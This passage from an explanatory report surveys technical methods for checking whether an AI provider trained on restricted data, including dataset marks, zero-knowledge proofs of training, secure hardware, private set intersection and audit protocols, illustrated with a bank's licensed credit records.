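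The researchers also ran the test on models that had not trained on the marked text, and none of the 12 p-values was below 0.10. They present this as evidence that the test is robust against false positives, but six of the 12 p-values were 0.98 or higher. If the formula were exact, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only about one in 50 would be that high. So the average score of an unmarked model can differ from one half, at least for some keys. Here the error made the test too cautious, but with another key it might lead to a false accusation.

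Instead of relying on the formula, the owner could score the same answers with 9,999 other random keys, which requires no further queries. If the provider didn't train on the marked data, the real key has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking first. But this works only if the prompts don't contain the mark, because a model that was never trained on the marked data could still repeat phrases from a marked excerpt in the prompt, and some of the mark with them.

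### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps so that they could recognise copies. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with books. They generated short passages with a language model, inserted one of these "traps" many times into each book, and included the books in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They then checked whether the model predicted the traps better than similar passages that nobody had published. To run this check on a hosted model, the owner sends the provider only the trap, not the book, but the service has to return word probabilities.

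The traps had to be long and repeated many times to work. A passage of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.748, compared with little more than 0.5 for existing tests on books without traps. With 100 repetitions, the AUC fell to 0.639, and a passage of 25 tokens was barely detectable even after 1,000. The books averaged 98,000 tokens, so the most effective trap would roughly double the length of a typical book. Meeus and colleagues accept that this is impractical for many authors. They suggest that online publishers spread a trap over many articles and hide it in the web pages' code. They confirmed that a web crawler collects such hidden text.

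A provider that removes repeated passages from its training data would also remove most copies of the trap. In 2024, Meeus and colleagues argued that most developers removed only duplicate documents, because searching for repeated passages took a lot of computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes inserting slightly different versions of the trap, which would be harder to find than exact copies.

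### Checking that a service did use the data

A customer can also mark data to check that a provider did train on it. For example, a hospital might pay a company to fine-tune a model on its records and want to know whether the company did so or just returned the original model. In *vTune*, by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, the customer adds extra examples that make up less than 1 percent of the dataset. Each is a copy of a real example with a secret phrase added to the end of the question and an unusual phrase, the signature, added to the start of the answer.

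The customer then asks the finished model about ten of these questions. In the experiments, the company passed if at least 10 percent of the answers contained the signature. A company that skipped the training would have to guess the signature, and the p-values were around 10⁻⁴⁰. The method worked with both GPT-4 and open models. But passing shows only that the company trained on some of the extra examples, so it may have left out part of the dataset. The customer gives the company the data voluntarily, so the test discloses nothing new.

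| Method | What the owner changes | What the owner sends in the test | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs (Huang and colleagues) | Every marked item, slightly | Both versions of each tested item | Labels or probabilities for images, loss for text |
| Taggants for images | 0.1 percent of the images | Random pixels | The ten most likely labels |
| Taggants for text | Less than 0.005 percent of the tokens | Meaningless prompts | The 20 most likely tokens |
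| TRACE | The wording of some or all texts | Questions or excerpts from the dataset | Text |
| Copyright traps | Adds a passage many times | The passage | Word probabilities |
| vTune | Adds fewer than 1 percent extra examples | Some of those examples | Text |

### Marks have to come first

These methods come too late for the 30,000 records the bank has already licensed. Marking also doesn't help if a thief copies the bank's own database, which contains the unmarked originals.

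Marks could still help if the fintech company receives new records every month. The bank could mark the next delivery and test later versions of the suspect model. It could also toss new coins for each company that licenses the data, so that each gets a different set of versions. A match would then indicate whose copy had leaked. In a related experiment, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a model on two datasets marked with different keys. Each key produced a strong signal on its own dataset and none on the other.

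### Is it safe to alter the records?

Changing an old bill by a few cents is unlikely to affect anyone's credit score, but even harmless changes may need permission. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the bank may have promised its licensee accurate records. A university that passes on a hospital's data may have no right to change it.

Rewriting clinical text is riskier. The medical answers that Zhang, Chen and colleagues rewrote scored an average of 0.91 out of 1 for similarity of meaning to the originals. A high average doesn't rule out a changed dose or a missing "not", so a clinician would have to check every rewritten note. Training on the rewritten text instead of the original also made one of the three models worse: Phi-3's score for word overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.30 to 0.17. The other two models' scores fell by at most 0.02.

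The owner could leave the real records unchanged and add fictitious ones. For example, the bank could invent 300 pairs of customers, add one from each pair to the 30,000 real records by coin toss, and tell the licensee that about 1 percent of the records are invented. The test would then send only invented customers to the provider. If the published customer won in 60 percent of the pairs, or 180 out of 300, the probability of a count at least that high with an innocent provider would be about 0.0003. But it isn't clear that a credit model would memorize individual records that well, since most research on marks uses images and text. In a medical dataset, 1 percent of invented patients could distort a study of a rare disease. Giving researchers a list of the fictitious patients would solve that problem but would let a dishonest recipient delete them.

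### Can the provider remove the mark?

Huang and colleagues tried several countermeasures on CIFAR-100, where the classifier normally reached 74 percent accuracy. The results below are for the hardest case, in which the model returns only labels and the owner doesn't know the correct ones.

| Countermeasure | Models caught | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 74% |
| Adding noise to training updates (differential privacy) | 2 of 20 | 64% |
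| Stopping training early | 3 of 20 | 67% |
| Adding strong noise to the images | 6 of 20 | 62% |
| Adding new random marks on top of the old ones | 20 of 20 | 70% |

The researchers conclude that a provider can escape detection only by making its model much worse. That seems right for image classifiers trained on the same data dozens of times. It is less convincing for large language models, which are often trained on a text only once and may memorise little of it even if the provider does nothing to prevent it.

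A provider can also look for pairs of nearly identical queries and give both the same answer. This defense failed with images because the owner sent randomly cropped copies. The bank can't crop a customer record, so the provider could easily spot two queries that differed only in one old bill unless the bank encrypted them.

*Unshaken by Weak Embedding*, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, points out that cleaning tools often look for a pattern that always leads to the same answer. Its mark therefore leads to several answers in fixed proportions, such as 60 percent A, 20 percent B and 20 percent C, and the owner checks for those proportions. With 1 percent of the data marked, it succeeded 89.4 percent of the time on average. Taggants worked with 0.1 percent when the owner's and provider's models matched, so the paper goes too far in saying that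 all earlier marks struggle when the owner alters 1 percent of the data or less. The new mark also held up in 13 adversarial settings, including three in which a data broker and the provider worked together to remove it. But the version for services that return only labels requires the owner to change the labels of marked records. For the bank, that could mean giving up to 300 real customers a false payment history.

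Later training can weaken a mark without erasing it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained one marked model further on 2.94 million unmarked examples, and the p-value rose from about 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶. Paraphrasing the text with another language model before training would probably weaken TRACE's mark more, because that mark consists entirely of word choices.

### When the test finds nothing

A random mark guarantees protection only against false accusations. Zhang, Pal and colleagues say that a failed vTune test does not show that the provider skipped the training. The provider may have used too few marked records, cleaned them, or trained a model that memorises little.

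In tests on models for computer code, *RepoMark* (2025) found that comparing published versions with unpublished ones detects use much more accurately than planting triggers does when the owner has only a few files. But the pair test can still miss small-scale use. Suppose the bank had marked all 30,000 records and the second company had trained on 1,000 of them. If the published version won in 56 percent of those 1,000 pairs and in half of the rest, it would be expected to win 15,060 pairs in total. A provider that had trained on none of the records would reach that count by chance about a quarter of the time.

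## Can the provider prove what it trained on?

Tests on a model's answers can miss 1,000 records out of 30,000 even if the bank marked them all. The provider doesn't need such tests, because it has the training files and can record every training step. If it could prove which files produced the finished weights, the auditor wouldn't have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

### Spot checks on a training record

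*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how an auditor could check a provider's claim about what it trained on. The provider hands over a transcript of the training run, which contains the dataset, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of the model's weights from different points in training, which developers of large models routinely save anyway.

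A dishonest provider could fake a transcript. For example, it could claim to have started from "random" weights that were really almost the finished ones. Or it could construct artificial data that pushes the weights in whatever direction it needs. To prevent this, the protocol fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The provider computes a hash of every item, a short value that changes completely if even one character of the item changes. It then combines the hashes into a seed:

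seed = hash(hash of item 1, hash of item 2, …, hash of the last item, a random number)

The provider chooses the random number, but the seed also depends on the dataset, and public programs turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the provider later removes one document from the dataset it reports, the seed changes and the checkpoints no longer match the resulting data order.

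The auditor recomputes the seed and then looks for signs of the training itself. A model predicts an item unusually well just after training on it, which Choi and colleagues measure like this:

memorisation of an item = average loss on held-out items − loss on this item

If the average held-out loss is 3.2 and the item's loss falls from 3.2 to 3.0, its memorisation rises from 0 to 0.2. In the experiments, memorisation usually peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the items, then faded. If the peak is missing, the provider may have invented the checkpoint or skipped some of the data.

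The auditor also measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, since a large jump may mean the provider has joined two different runs. If a segment looks suspicious, the auditor can retrain it and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the auditor has to allow for some distance between the two.

If the auditor tests 1 percent of the items, the seed and memorisation checks take about 1.3 percent as much computing as the training did. Retraining segments takes additional computing and requires suitable hardware.

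Choi and colleagues tried the checks on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model. The checks exposed joined runs and invented checkpoints, and gave a warning when the provider had skipped as little as 5 percent of a segment. Undisclosed additions are harder to find, because the auditor cannot test memorisation of items that the provider never listed. Retraining did reveal extra computer code in one segment, but the addition was about 25 million tokens, or 5 percent of the segment's roughly 490 million. The university's 1,000 discharge notes, at 500 tokens each, would add only 500,000. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that because their method can miss small undisclosed additions, it also cannot detect copyright violations.

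Because the auditor sees the provider's data, code and weights, Choi and colleagues suggest using an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The provider would hand over only hashes in advance and bring the full files to the cluster for the check. The bank could send its own expert-approved copy of the records to the same cluster, where an arbiter could compare them directly with the training set without showing them to the provider. The spot checks would help the arbiter confirm that the training set was genuine, but they would probably not reveal it if the provider had left out just those 30,000 records.

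### Proving the steps without showing them

Cryptographers have tried to replace the trusted auditor with a proof that anyone can check. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system for a customer who uploads data to a cloud company, pays the company to train a model, and wants to know that it did all the work. Proving every step would take too much computation, so the company proves only some steps, which the customer picks at random.

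If the company faked a fraction f of the steps, the chance that k random checks all miss them is about (1 − f)^k. With 10 percent of the steps faked and 50 checks, the chance is 0.5 percent. But if the company used undisclosed data in only one step out of 10,000, 50 checks would miss it 99.5 percent of the time. Random checks are therefore more useful to a customer who fears that the company skipped work than to an owner looking for a few of its own records. The customer, unlike the owner, also gives the company the data from the start.

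*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined a stronger goal. The provider commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that a stated training procedure produced the model from the dataset, without revealing either. The paper's system handles logistic regression, a simple formula that many lenders use for credit scores. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, a system for neural networks. Kaizen produces a proof after each update of the model's weights, so the provider does not have to decide in advance how long to train.

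Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare the costs of these systems with those of ZkAudit, an auditing system from 2024:

| System | Model | Number of weights | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | 600 seconds, plus 3,690 for the commitments | 30 seconds |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per iteration, plus 218 for the commitments | 0.13 seconds |
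| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per iteration | About 0.01 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 1,000 training iterations would take about ten days. The training of a logistic regression credit model would be much easier to prove, since a model with 23 inputs has only 24 weights.

### How ZkAudit works

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed ZkAudit for cases such as a rightsholder who wants to know whether a model was trained on a copyrighted work. It works as follows:

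1. The provider commits to every training example and publishes the commitments.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order of the examples, because a provider that chose the order itself could use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model.
3. The provider trains the model and proves that it computed each step correctly. The model starts from random weights or from a public model.
4. The provider publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
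5. The auditor sends an audit function, a program that takes the training data and the weights as inputs and returns an answer. The provider runs it on the committed data and weights, then publishes the answer with a further proof.

In each training step, the provider calculates how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. This rate of change is called the gradient. The provider then updates every weight:

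new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

To prove that it did the calculation correctly, the provider writes it as a long list of equations between whole numbers. For example, it can show that 17 divided by 5 is 3, remainder 2, by showing that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder is less than 5. The proof system combines all the equations into polynomials, so that a verifier can check them together without seeing the numbers.

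Weights are not whole numbers, so the provider multiplies them by a scale factor and rounds. With a factor of 32,768, a weight of 0.25 becomes 8,192. Rounding matters because the learning rate is often around 0.01, which makes the updates very small. Rounding to the nearest whole number instead of rounding down raised one model's accuracy on a standard image test from 59.1 to 70.4 percent.

A larger scale factor makes the training more accurate but the proof slower to generate. Proving the training step for one image took 47.5 seconds with a factor of 4,096 and 328.3 seconds with 32,768. Verifying the proof took about 10 milliseconds in both cases, and the proof was 9 kilobytes. With the larger factor, accuracy on three image collections was within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training.

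At 328.3 seconds per image, proving one pass over a collection of 1,020 flower photographs would take 93 hours on one machine, and training usually takes several passes. By using smaller models and lower precision, the researchers cut the estimated cost of a proven training run to $282, with accuracy within 1 percent of ordinary training. They trained the models in full but calculated what the proofs would cost instead of generating them all. They give a cost of $108 for a copyright audit of the flower photographs, or about 10 cents per image. That appears to cover only the audit function, so the training proofs would cost extra.

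The time and money needed for the bank's problem look manageable. ZkAudit took 10.49 seconds per example to prove the training of a small film-recommendation model, with no loss of accuracy. A credit model with 23 inputs could be even smaller. Even at that rate, one pass over 100,000 customers would take about 12 days on one machine and cost about $375 at the paper's cloud prices. The provider could also split the work between machines. However, many credit models use decision trees, and ZkAudit can only prove training by gradient descent.

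A bigger obstacle is that the provider has to prepare for the proof before training starts. It has to train in this whole-number arithmetic and follow the prescribed order, and the second company almost certainly did neither. That company could train a new model with a proof, but the proof would not cover the model it already sells.

### Whose secrets does ZkAudit protect?

The copyright audit compares images by their features, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from each image so that similar images get similar lists. The provider proves that the features of every training image differ from those of the rightsholder's image. To do this, the provider needs the rightsholder's image or its features, which it receives as part of the audit function.

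The zero-knowledge proof hides the provider's data and weights, but the provider can still see the data being checked. This hardly matters to a photographer whose pictures are already public, but the bank would have to put its 30,000 records, or features that could reveal much of what they contain, into the audit function. Keeping both sides' records secret requires a protocol for matching two secret datasets.

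Unlike asking the provider directly, ZkAudit makes the provider commit to its training set before it learns what the bank is looking for. The provider therefore cannot delete the matching records afterwards and still produce a valid proof. It can still refuse to run the audit function, though. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that a provider might reject a function that returned the whole training set, so the two sides need to agree on which functions are acceptable.

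The provider also has to reveal the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. But the alternatives have drawbacks too. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer image network using secure multi-party computation with protection against cheating could require up to 5 petabytes of communication, which would incur about $450,000 in network fees alone.

### Language models

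The models in the table have at most about ten million weights, while current language models have billions. Some newer systems prove only part of the training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) includes one of them, VeriLoRA, in its review of the field. VeriLoRA proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Proving one step on a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 250 seconds on an A100 chip, so 1,000 steps would take about three days. A provider could use such a system to show which dataset it fine-tuned on, but not how the original model was trained.

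Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to avoid proving the training steps altogether. In their main example, a hospital signs a short description of a dataset, including a hash of its contents, and gives the dataset to the provider. The provider fine-tunes a language model and commits to the change in its weights, ΔW. It then computes a kind of fingerprint of that change for each layer:

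B = ΔW₁ × v₁ + ΔW₂ × v₂ + …

The numbers v₁, v₂ and so on come from random values that the provider used to commit to the hospital's signature and description. For each answer the model gives, the provider proves that the signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between the new and old weights, and that it computed B correctly. It also links the proof to the user's question and the answer.

None of these checks depends on how the provider produced ΔW. If the provider obtained a signed cancer dataset but fine-tuned the model on stolen records instead, the signature would still be valid, ΔW would still be the difference between the weights, and the provider could still compute B correctly. All three would also hold if the provider had added random numbers to the weights.

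Namazi and colleagues nevertheless say their system gives strong statistical evidence that the model's weights could only have come from training on the claimed data. Their soundness theorem proves much less, since it counts a proof as forged only if it contains a description that the hospital never signed. They suggest combining ZKPROV with a proof of training such as Kaizen, which would close the gap but bring back the computation that ZKPROV was meant to avoid.

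The reported speed is also unclear. One table gives proving times of 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, but a comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds. The paper lists the same three timings for models with 8, 16 and 32 layers as it does for one, two and three datasets.

Liang and colleagues' system also doesn't prove how the model was trained, although their paper's title includes the words "proof of training". The provider commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the provider proves the model's loss on them. For a 512-token text, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds with a model of 13 billion. These totals are sums of the times for separate operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof might take longer.

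The system could help with membership tests, because the provider cannot switch to another model or report a false loss. At 50 seconds per text, testing 1,000 discharge notes and 1,000 held-out notes would take about 28 hours. But the provider sees every text. The proof guarantees only that the loss is correct, and a low loss can have causes other than training.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

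In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design meant to make proofs of training practical for frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. They cite an earlier estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and they expect their design to add only 2 to 10 percent.

The design records the whole run but proves only small samples of it, which saves most of the work. Before training, the provider commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, its chips hash some of the intermediate results in every layer at every step. Devices that the auditor installs on the network cables also hash the traffic between machines, which makes it harder for the provider to fake a run.

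The auditor can then challenge any step. The provider repeats that step from saved weights and proves that randomly chosen numbers in it are correct and match the earlier hashes. If 1 percent of the numbers in a result are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the chips use, so the provider would not have to train in whole numbers, which ZkAudit requires.

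Most of the extra training time comes from making the computation exactly repeatable. Graphics chips normally add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. Preventing this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply this figure to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and estimate that hashing would add another 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The hashing estimate assumes a better-optimised program than their current one, which adds 1.6 to 3.3 percent.

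These figures leave out the computation needed to answer challenges. At the proving speed the researchers assume, a proof for one step of the 405-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips. An auditor could therefore check only a tiny part of a run with millions of steps. Checking so few steps may be enough to catch a provider that used a different procedure throughout, but not one that added a few restricted records. If ten steps in a million used such records, checking 100 random steps would catch the provider only about once in a thousand audits.

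Nobody has built the complete system, so the claim in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' title that verification "is possible" is premature. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, in native floating-point arithmetic. They want to demonstrate this for a language model with at least a million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and acknowledge that they would have to redesign the protocol if they failed.

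The proposal also covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many current frontier models use only some of their weights for each token, and developers train them further with reinforcement learning. The proposal leaves such models and reinforcement learning to later versions.

### Training inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can document a complete training run with less overhead. The provider trains the model on protected machines, and the training program hashes the dataset as it reads it and the weights when it finishes. The hardware's attestation includes both hashes and a hash of the program itself. An auditor who has checked the program's code can conclude that it produced those weights from that dataset, without seeing either.

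Until recently, secure hardware was mostly limited to ordinary processors, which are too slow for training large models. *PAL*M* (2026) explains that newer graphics chips, such as Nvidia's H100, can take part in the protected computation, so training can happen inside it. In the setup Asad and Grunseid tested, an outsider checks two signed reports, one from Intel about the protected virtual machine and one from Nvidia about the graphics chips. The chips release the keys for their encrypted connections only after these checks succeed.

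The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown for answering queries at under 7 percent with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, and close to zero with one of 70 billion. Encrypting the connections between chips may slow training more, because the chips also exchange large amounts of data to combine their weight updates. Even a much larger slowdown would be small compared with the minutes that ZkAudit needs for a single image.

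A provider with older graphics chips could split training between a protected processor and an unprotected graphics chip. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes this approach for differentially private training, which adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one record. The processor keeps the model's weights, generates the noise and updates the model, while the graphics chip does the heavy calculations. The processor repeats a random sample of those calculations to check them, which is more likely to catch widespread cheating than a few false results.

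Physical access is an even bigger weakness for training than for queries, because a provider that trains in its own data centre has months to try the attack Chuang and colleagues used to forge attestations. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because its security does not depend on who owns the machine.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also object that only a few companies make secure chips, so governments might not trust them to verify an international treaty. The bank and a credit-scoring company would probably worry less. For a large model, training on protected machines in an independent data centre is the more realistic choice today. A zero-knowledge proof could work instead for a small credit model.

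### Where did the committed dataset come from?

At best, these methods can all show that certain weights came from a committed dataset. They do not show how the provider got the dataset or whether it had permission to use it. If the second company had trained on the bank's records, it could include them in the committed dataset and still produce a valid proof. A commitment hides its contents, so the bank could not tell from the proof that its customers' records were included.

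The provider could also keep the records out of the committed dataset and still benefit from them. It could secretly train one model on the bank's records, use that model to score a million invented customers, and train its commercial model on those scores. A proof that the commercial model was trained on the committed dataset would still be correct.

The starting weights create a similar gap. ZkAudit lets a provider start from a public model, and LoRA fine-tuning always starts from an existing one. If that model had already learned from the restricted data, a proof of the later training would not reveal it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose to start with pretraining partly for this reason.

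Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that a full audit must also establish that the input data are valid. Signatures like those in ZKPROV could help if each licensor signed its data before delivery and the provider proved that every training record had such a signature. But the bank's 30,000 records could all carry the bank's signature and still have been used to train a model other than the one the bank licensed them for.

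## Can two secret datasets be matched against each other?

A proof of training does not show whether any of the bank's 30,000 records are in the committed dataset. The bank has to find that out without revealing its records to the provider or seeing anyone else's.

Two datasets can be matched by comparing hashes, but this protects only records that nobody can guess. Each side would hash its records and send the other the list, and equal hashes would mean equal records. Someone who knows everything about a customer except whether he defaulted could then hash both versions of his record and see which one is on the list.

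### Matching five records with five

Private set intersection avoids this problem by having each side scramble the records with a secret number of its own. Suppose that each side has five records, and that a public rule turns every record into a number:

- Bank: 2, 5, 7, 11, 13
- Provider: 3, 5, 8, 13, 17

The bank's secret is 3 and the provider's is 5. To scramble a number, each side raises it to the power of its secret and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The bank turns 5 into 10, for example, because 5³ = 125 = 5 × 23 + 10. The two sides then do the following:

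1. The bank scrambles its records and sends 8, 10, 21, 20, 12.
2. The provider scrambles these again with its own secret and returns 16, 19, 14, 10, 18, in the same order.
3. The provider scrambles its own records and sends 13, 20, 16, 4, 21.
4. The bank scrambles those again and gets 12, 19, 2, 18, 15.

The two secrets give the same result whichever is applied first, so a record that both sides hold ends up as the same number. Here 19 and 18 appear in both results. They are second and fifth in the bank's list, so the bank knows that the provider also has records 5 and 13. The provider learns only how many records the bank entered. If the provider shuffles the list in step 2, the bank learns that two records match but not which two.

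With a number as small as 23, either side could find the other's secret by trying every possibility. Real protocols use numbers too large for that. Neither side can then test guesses alone, because every comparison requires both secrets.

The bank could still test guesses by entering them as its own records. Sharma describes a variant that makes this harder, in which a trusted judge checks and signs the bank's list before matching starts. In one version, the judge sees only part of the list.

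Exact matching is a mature technology. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* that existing services use it to find a user's contacts and check for leaked passwords. Sharma cites protocols that match two lists of a million items in under six seconds over a 100-megabit connection, so the bank's list is not too long to match this way.

### Records that have changed

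Changing one digit of a record completely changes its scrambled number. The second credit company may have rounded the bills, converted them to another currency or dropped the column for marital status, and any of these would hide every match. A dishonest provider could also hide them by adding a cent to each bill.

The bank could reduce the risk by matching on fewer facts. Six monthly bills are enough to identify most customers, so the two sides could agree to round the bills and ignore the other 17 facts. But if they round to the nearest hundred, bills of 149 and 151 still become different numbers, 100 and 200. Customers who never used their cards would all have six zeros and match each other by chance.

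Fuzzy private set intersection looks for records that are close instead of identical. It treats each record as a point in space, with one dimension per fact, and reports pairs within an agreed distance. Comparing every pair from lists of 30,000 and 100,000 records would take three billion encrypted comparisons. To avoid that, many protocols divide the space into cells and compare only points in nearby cells. A point's neighbourhood can extend into two cells in each dimension, so it can cover up to 2^d cells for d facts. That is 64 cells per customer with six bills, but about 8.4 million with all 23 facts, or 250 billion for the whole list.

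For data with many dimensions, Hao and colleagues offer another protocol whose workload grows only in proportion to the number of facts. It requires that no two records on the same side have similar values in any dimension, which rules out customer records. Two customers aged 41 would break the rule, and a column for sex with two possible values would limit each side to two customers.

The six bills are a more realistic target. For data with two to eight dimensions, Hao and colleagues report that their protocol runs up to 145 times as fast as a 2025 protocol, with up to 20 times less communication. Both sides would first have to remove customers whose six bills are nearly identical, because the protocol allows only one record per cell. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) reports tests with 4 to 16 dimensions and up to 65,536 records per side, enough for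 the bank's list. But according to *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026), the field is still at an early stage, and high overhead hinders practical use.

For text, the university could split each discharge note into overlapping eight-word sequences and match those exactly. A 300-word note has 293 such sequences, and changing one word spoils at most eight of them. At that length, the university's 1,000 notes would produce 293,000 sequences, which is easily manageable, but the training data for a language model trained on trillions of words would produce trillions. The largest exact match that Sharma cites had a billion items and relied on an outside server. Stock phrases of eight words, such as "the patient was discharged home in stable condition", would also match by chance.

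A language model can also compare texts by meaning. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that does this in secure hardware, so that neither side sees the other's texts. With the system's protections on, three small models had modest F1 scores, between 0.64 and 0.69. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are correct and the share of real matches that the system finds. If both shares were two thirds, the score would be 0.67, and one reported match in three would be wrong. Without the protections, the model revealed private entries in response to adversarial questions.

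### The provider can enter a false list

Even a perfect matching protocol compares only the lists that the two sides enter. If the provider deletes the bank's 30,000 records from its list before entering it, the protocol will correctly report that the lists have nothing in common. Protocols that cryptographers call secure against "malicious" participants don't prevent this, because the provider can follow every step correctly with an incomplete list.

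To prevent this, the provider would have to commit to its list beforehand, as in ZkAudit, and prove that training on the listed data produced the model. Like other multi-party computations, an ordinary private set intersection also leaves nothing for a court to check afterwards.

### Sending a program to the data

The auditor could also send a program to the provider, which would run it on the training set and return only the result. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial of this approach. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with the AI research group EleutherAI, which hosted a non-public training set of more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web data, but the UK's AI safety institute had supplied a collection with a lot of text about three biological agents. The evaluator had to find out whether the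 training set covered these agents without reading the documents.

EleutherAI gave the evaluator mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data. EleutherAI then reviewed the code, allowed it to run on the real documents, inspected the results and released a summary, without the evaluator ever seeing a document.

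The program ranked documents by how prominently a search term appeared in them, and flagged roughly 60. The quality of the search varied:

| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |

The team could calculate these percentages because it knew which documents were relevant. An auditor of a commercial provider would not know that, so OpenMined recommends first measuring a program's accuracy on other data.

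This approach protects the provider's data but not the auditor's, because the provider reads the program. That doesn't matter if the program searches for "influenza", but the bank's program would have to contain its customers' records. The provider also controls which files the program runs on and can inspect the results before releasing them. OpenMined left it to future work to prove that an evaluation ran as specified on the promised data. Secure hardware could help with both problems by hiding the bank's records from the provider and signing a hash of the files that the program read.

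*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) proposes similar cooperation, in which a provider and an outside party publish statistics on how much of a test set appears in the provider's secret training data. Test questions are often public, so the provider may be the only side with data to keep secret.

### Audits of jointly trained models

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) deals with false inputs in a different setting. Several banks could train a credit model on all their customers without showing each other any records by using secure multi-party computation, which splits every record between several servers. If a customer later complains about a decision, the auditor needs to examine the training data, and a bank with something to hide could submit a cleaned-up dataset for the audit.

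The researchers' system, called Arc, prevents this with receipts:

1. Each bank commits to its dataset before training, and the servers check that the data it entered match the commitment.
2. The servers train the model, commit to it and sign a receipt that lists all the commitments.
3. Anyone who gets a prediction from the model also gets an extended receipt that covers the input and the answer.
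4. To start an audit, that person presents the receipt. The banks and the model's owner enter their data again, and the servers check everything against the receipt. They then run an agreed audit program and reveal only its result. If someone's data have changed, the servers can tell whose.

The servers have to check the data without seeing them. Arc does this by treating a dataset as the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose a bank committed to the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and the servers then pick the random point 10:

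4 × 10 + 7 × 100 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,740

If the bank has since changed the 7 to an 8, the servers get 2,840 from the new data, and the bank cannot prove that its old commitment gives the same value. Real systems pick the point from such a huge range that altered data will almost certainly give a different result. The bank also adds a secret random number to both sides of the comparison so that the value reveals nothing about its data.

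This check adds little computing time because servers can easily add split numbers and multiply them by known ones. Training a small logistic regression model on census data took 119 seconds, and Arc added 5 seconds. Checking the data with an ordinary hash function instead would have added 545 seconds. For a language model with 85 million weights, the researchers estimate 5.4 days of training plus 11 minutes for Arc. These times are for servers that follow the protocol and are connected by a fast local network. Most of the time goes to the joint training, which takes far longer than ordinary training.

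Arc already includes an audit program that estimates which training records most influenced a prediction. The banks could also agree on a program that looks for particular records, though Lycklama and colleagues did not test one. But Arc works only if every data owner takes part from the start. The second credit company trained its model alone, so there are no receipts to check. Receipts also show only that a participant entered the same records twice, not whether it had a right to them.

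### The Delft protocol

Sharma's master's thesis, which he defended at Delft in July 2026, combines matching with a proof of training for a provider that trains alone. The work is divided as follows:

| Who | What they produce | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | A short commitment to its whole set of records | Before training |
| Provider | A commitment to each column of its training set, and another to each record | Before training |
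| Provider | A proof that it computed each training step correctly | After training |
| Bank | For every record in the provider's training set, a proof that it is or is not in the bank's set | At the audit |
| Auditor | A check of all the proofs, and a list of the matches | At the audit |

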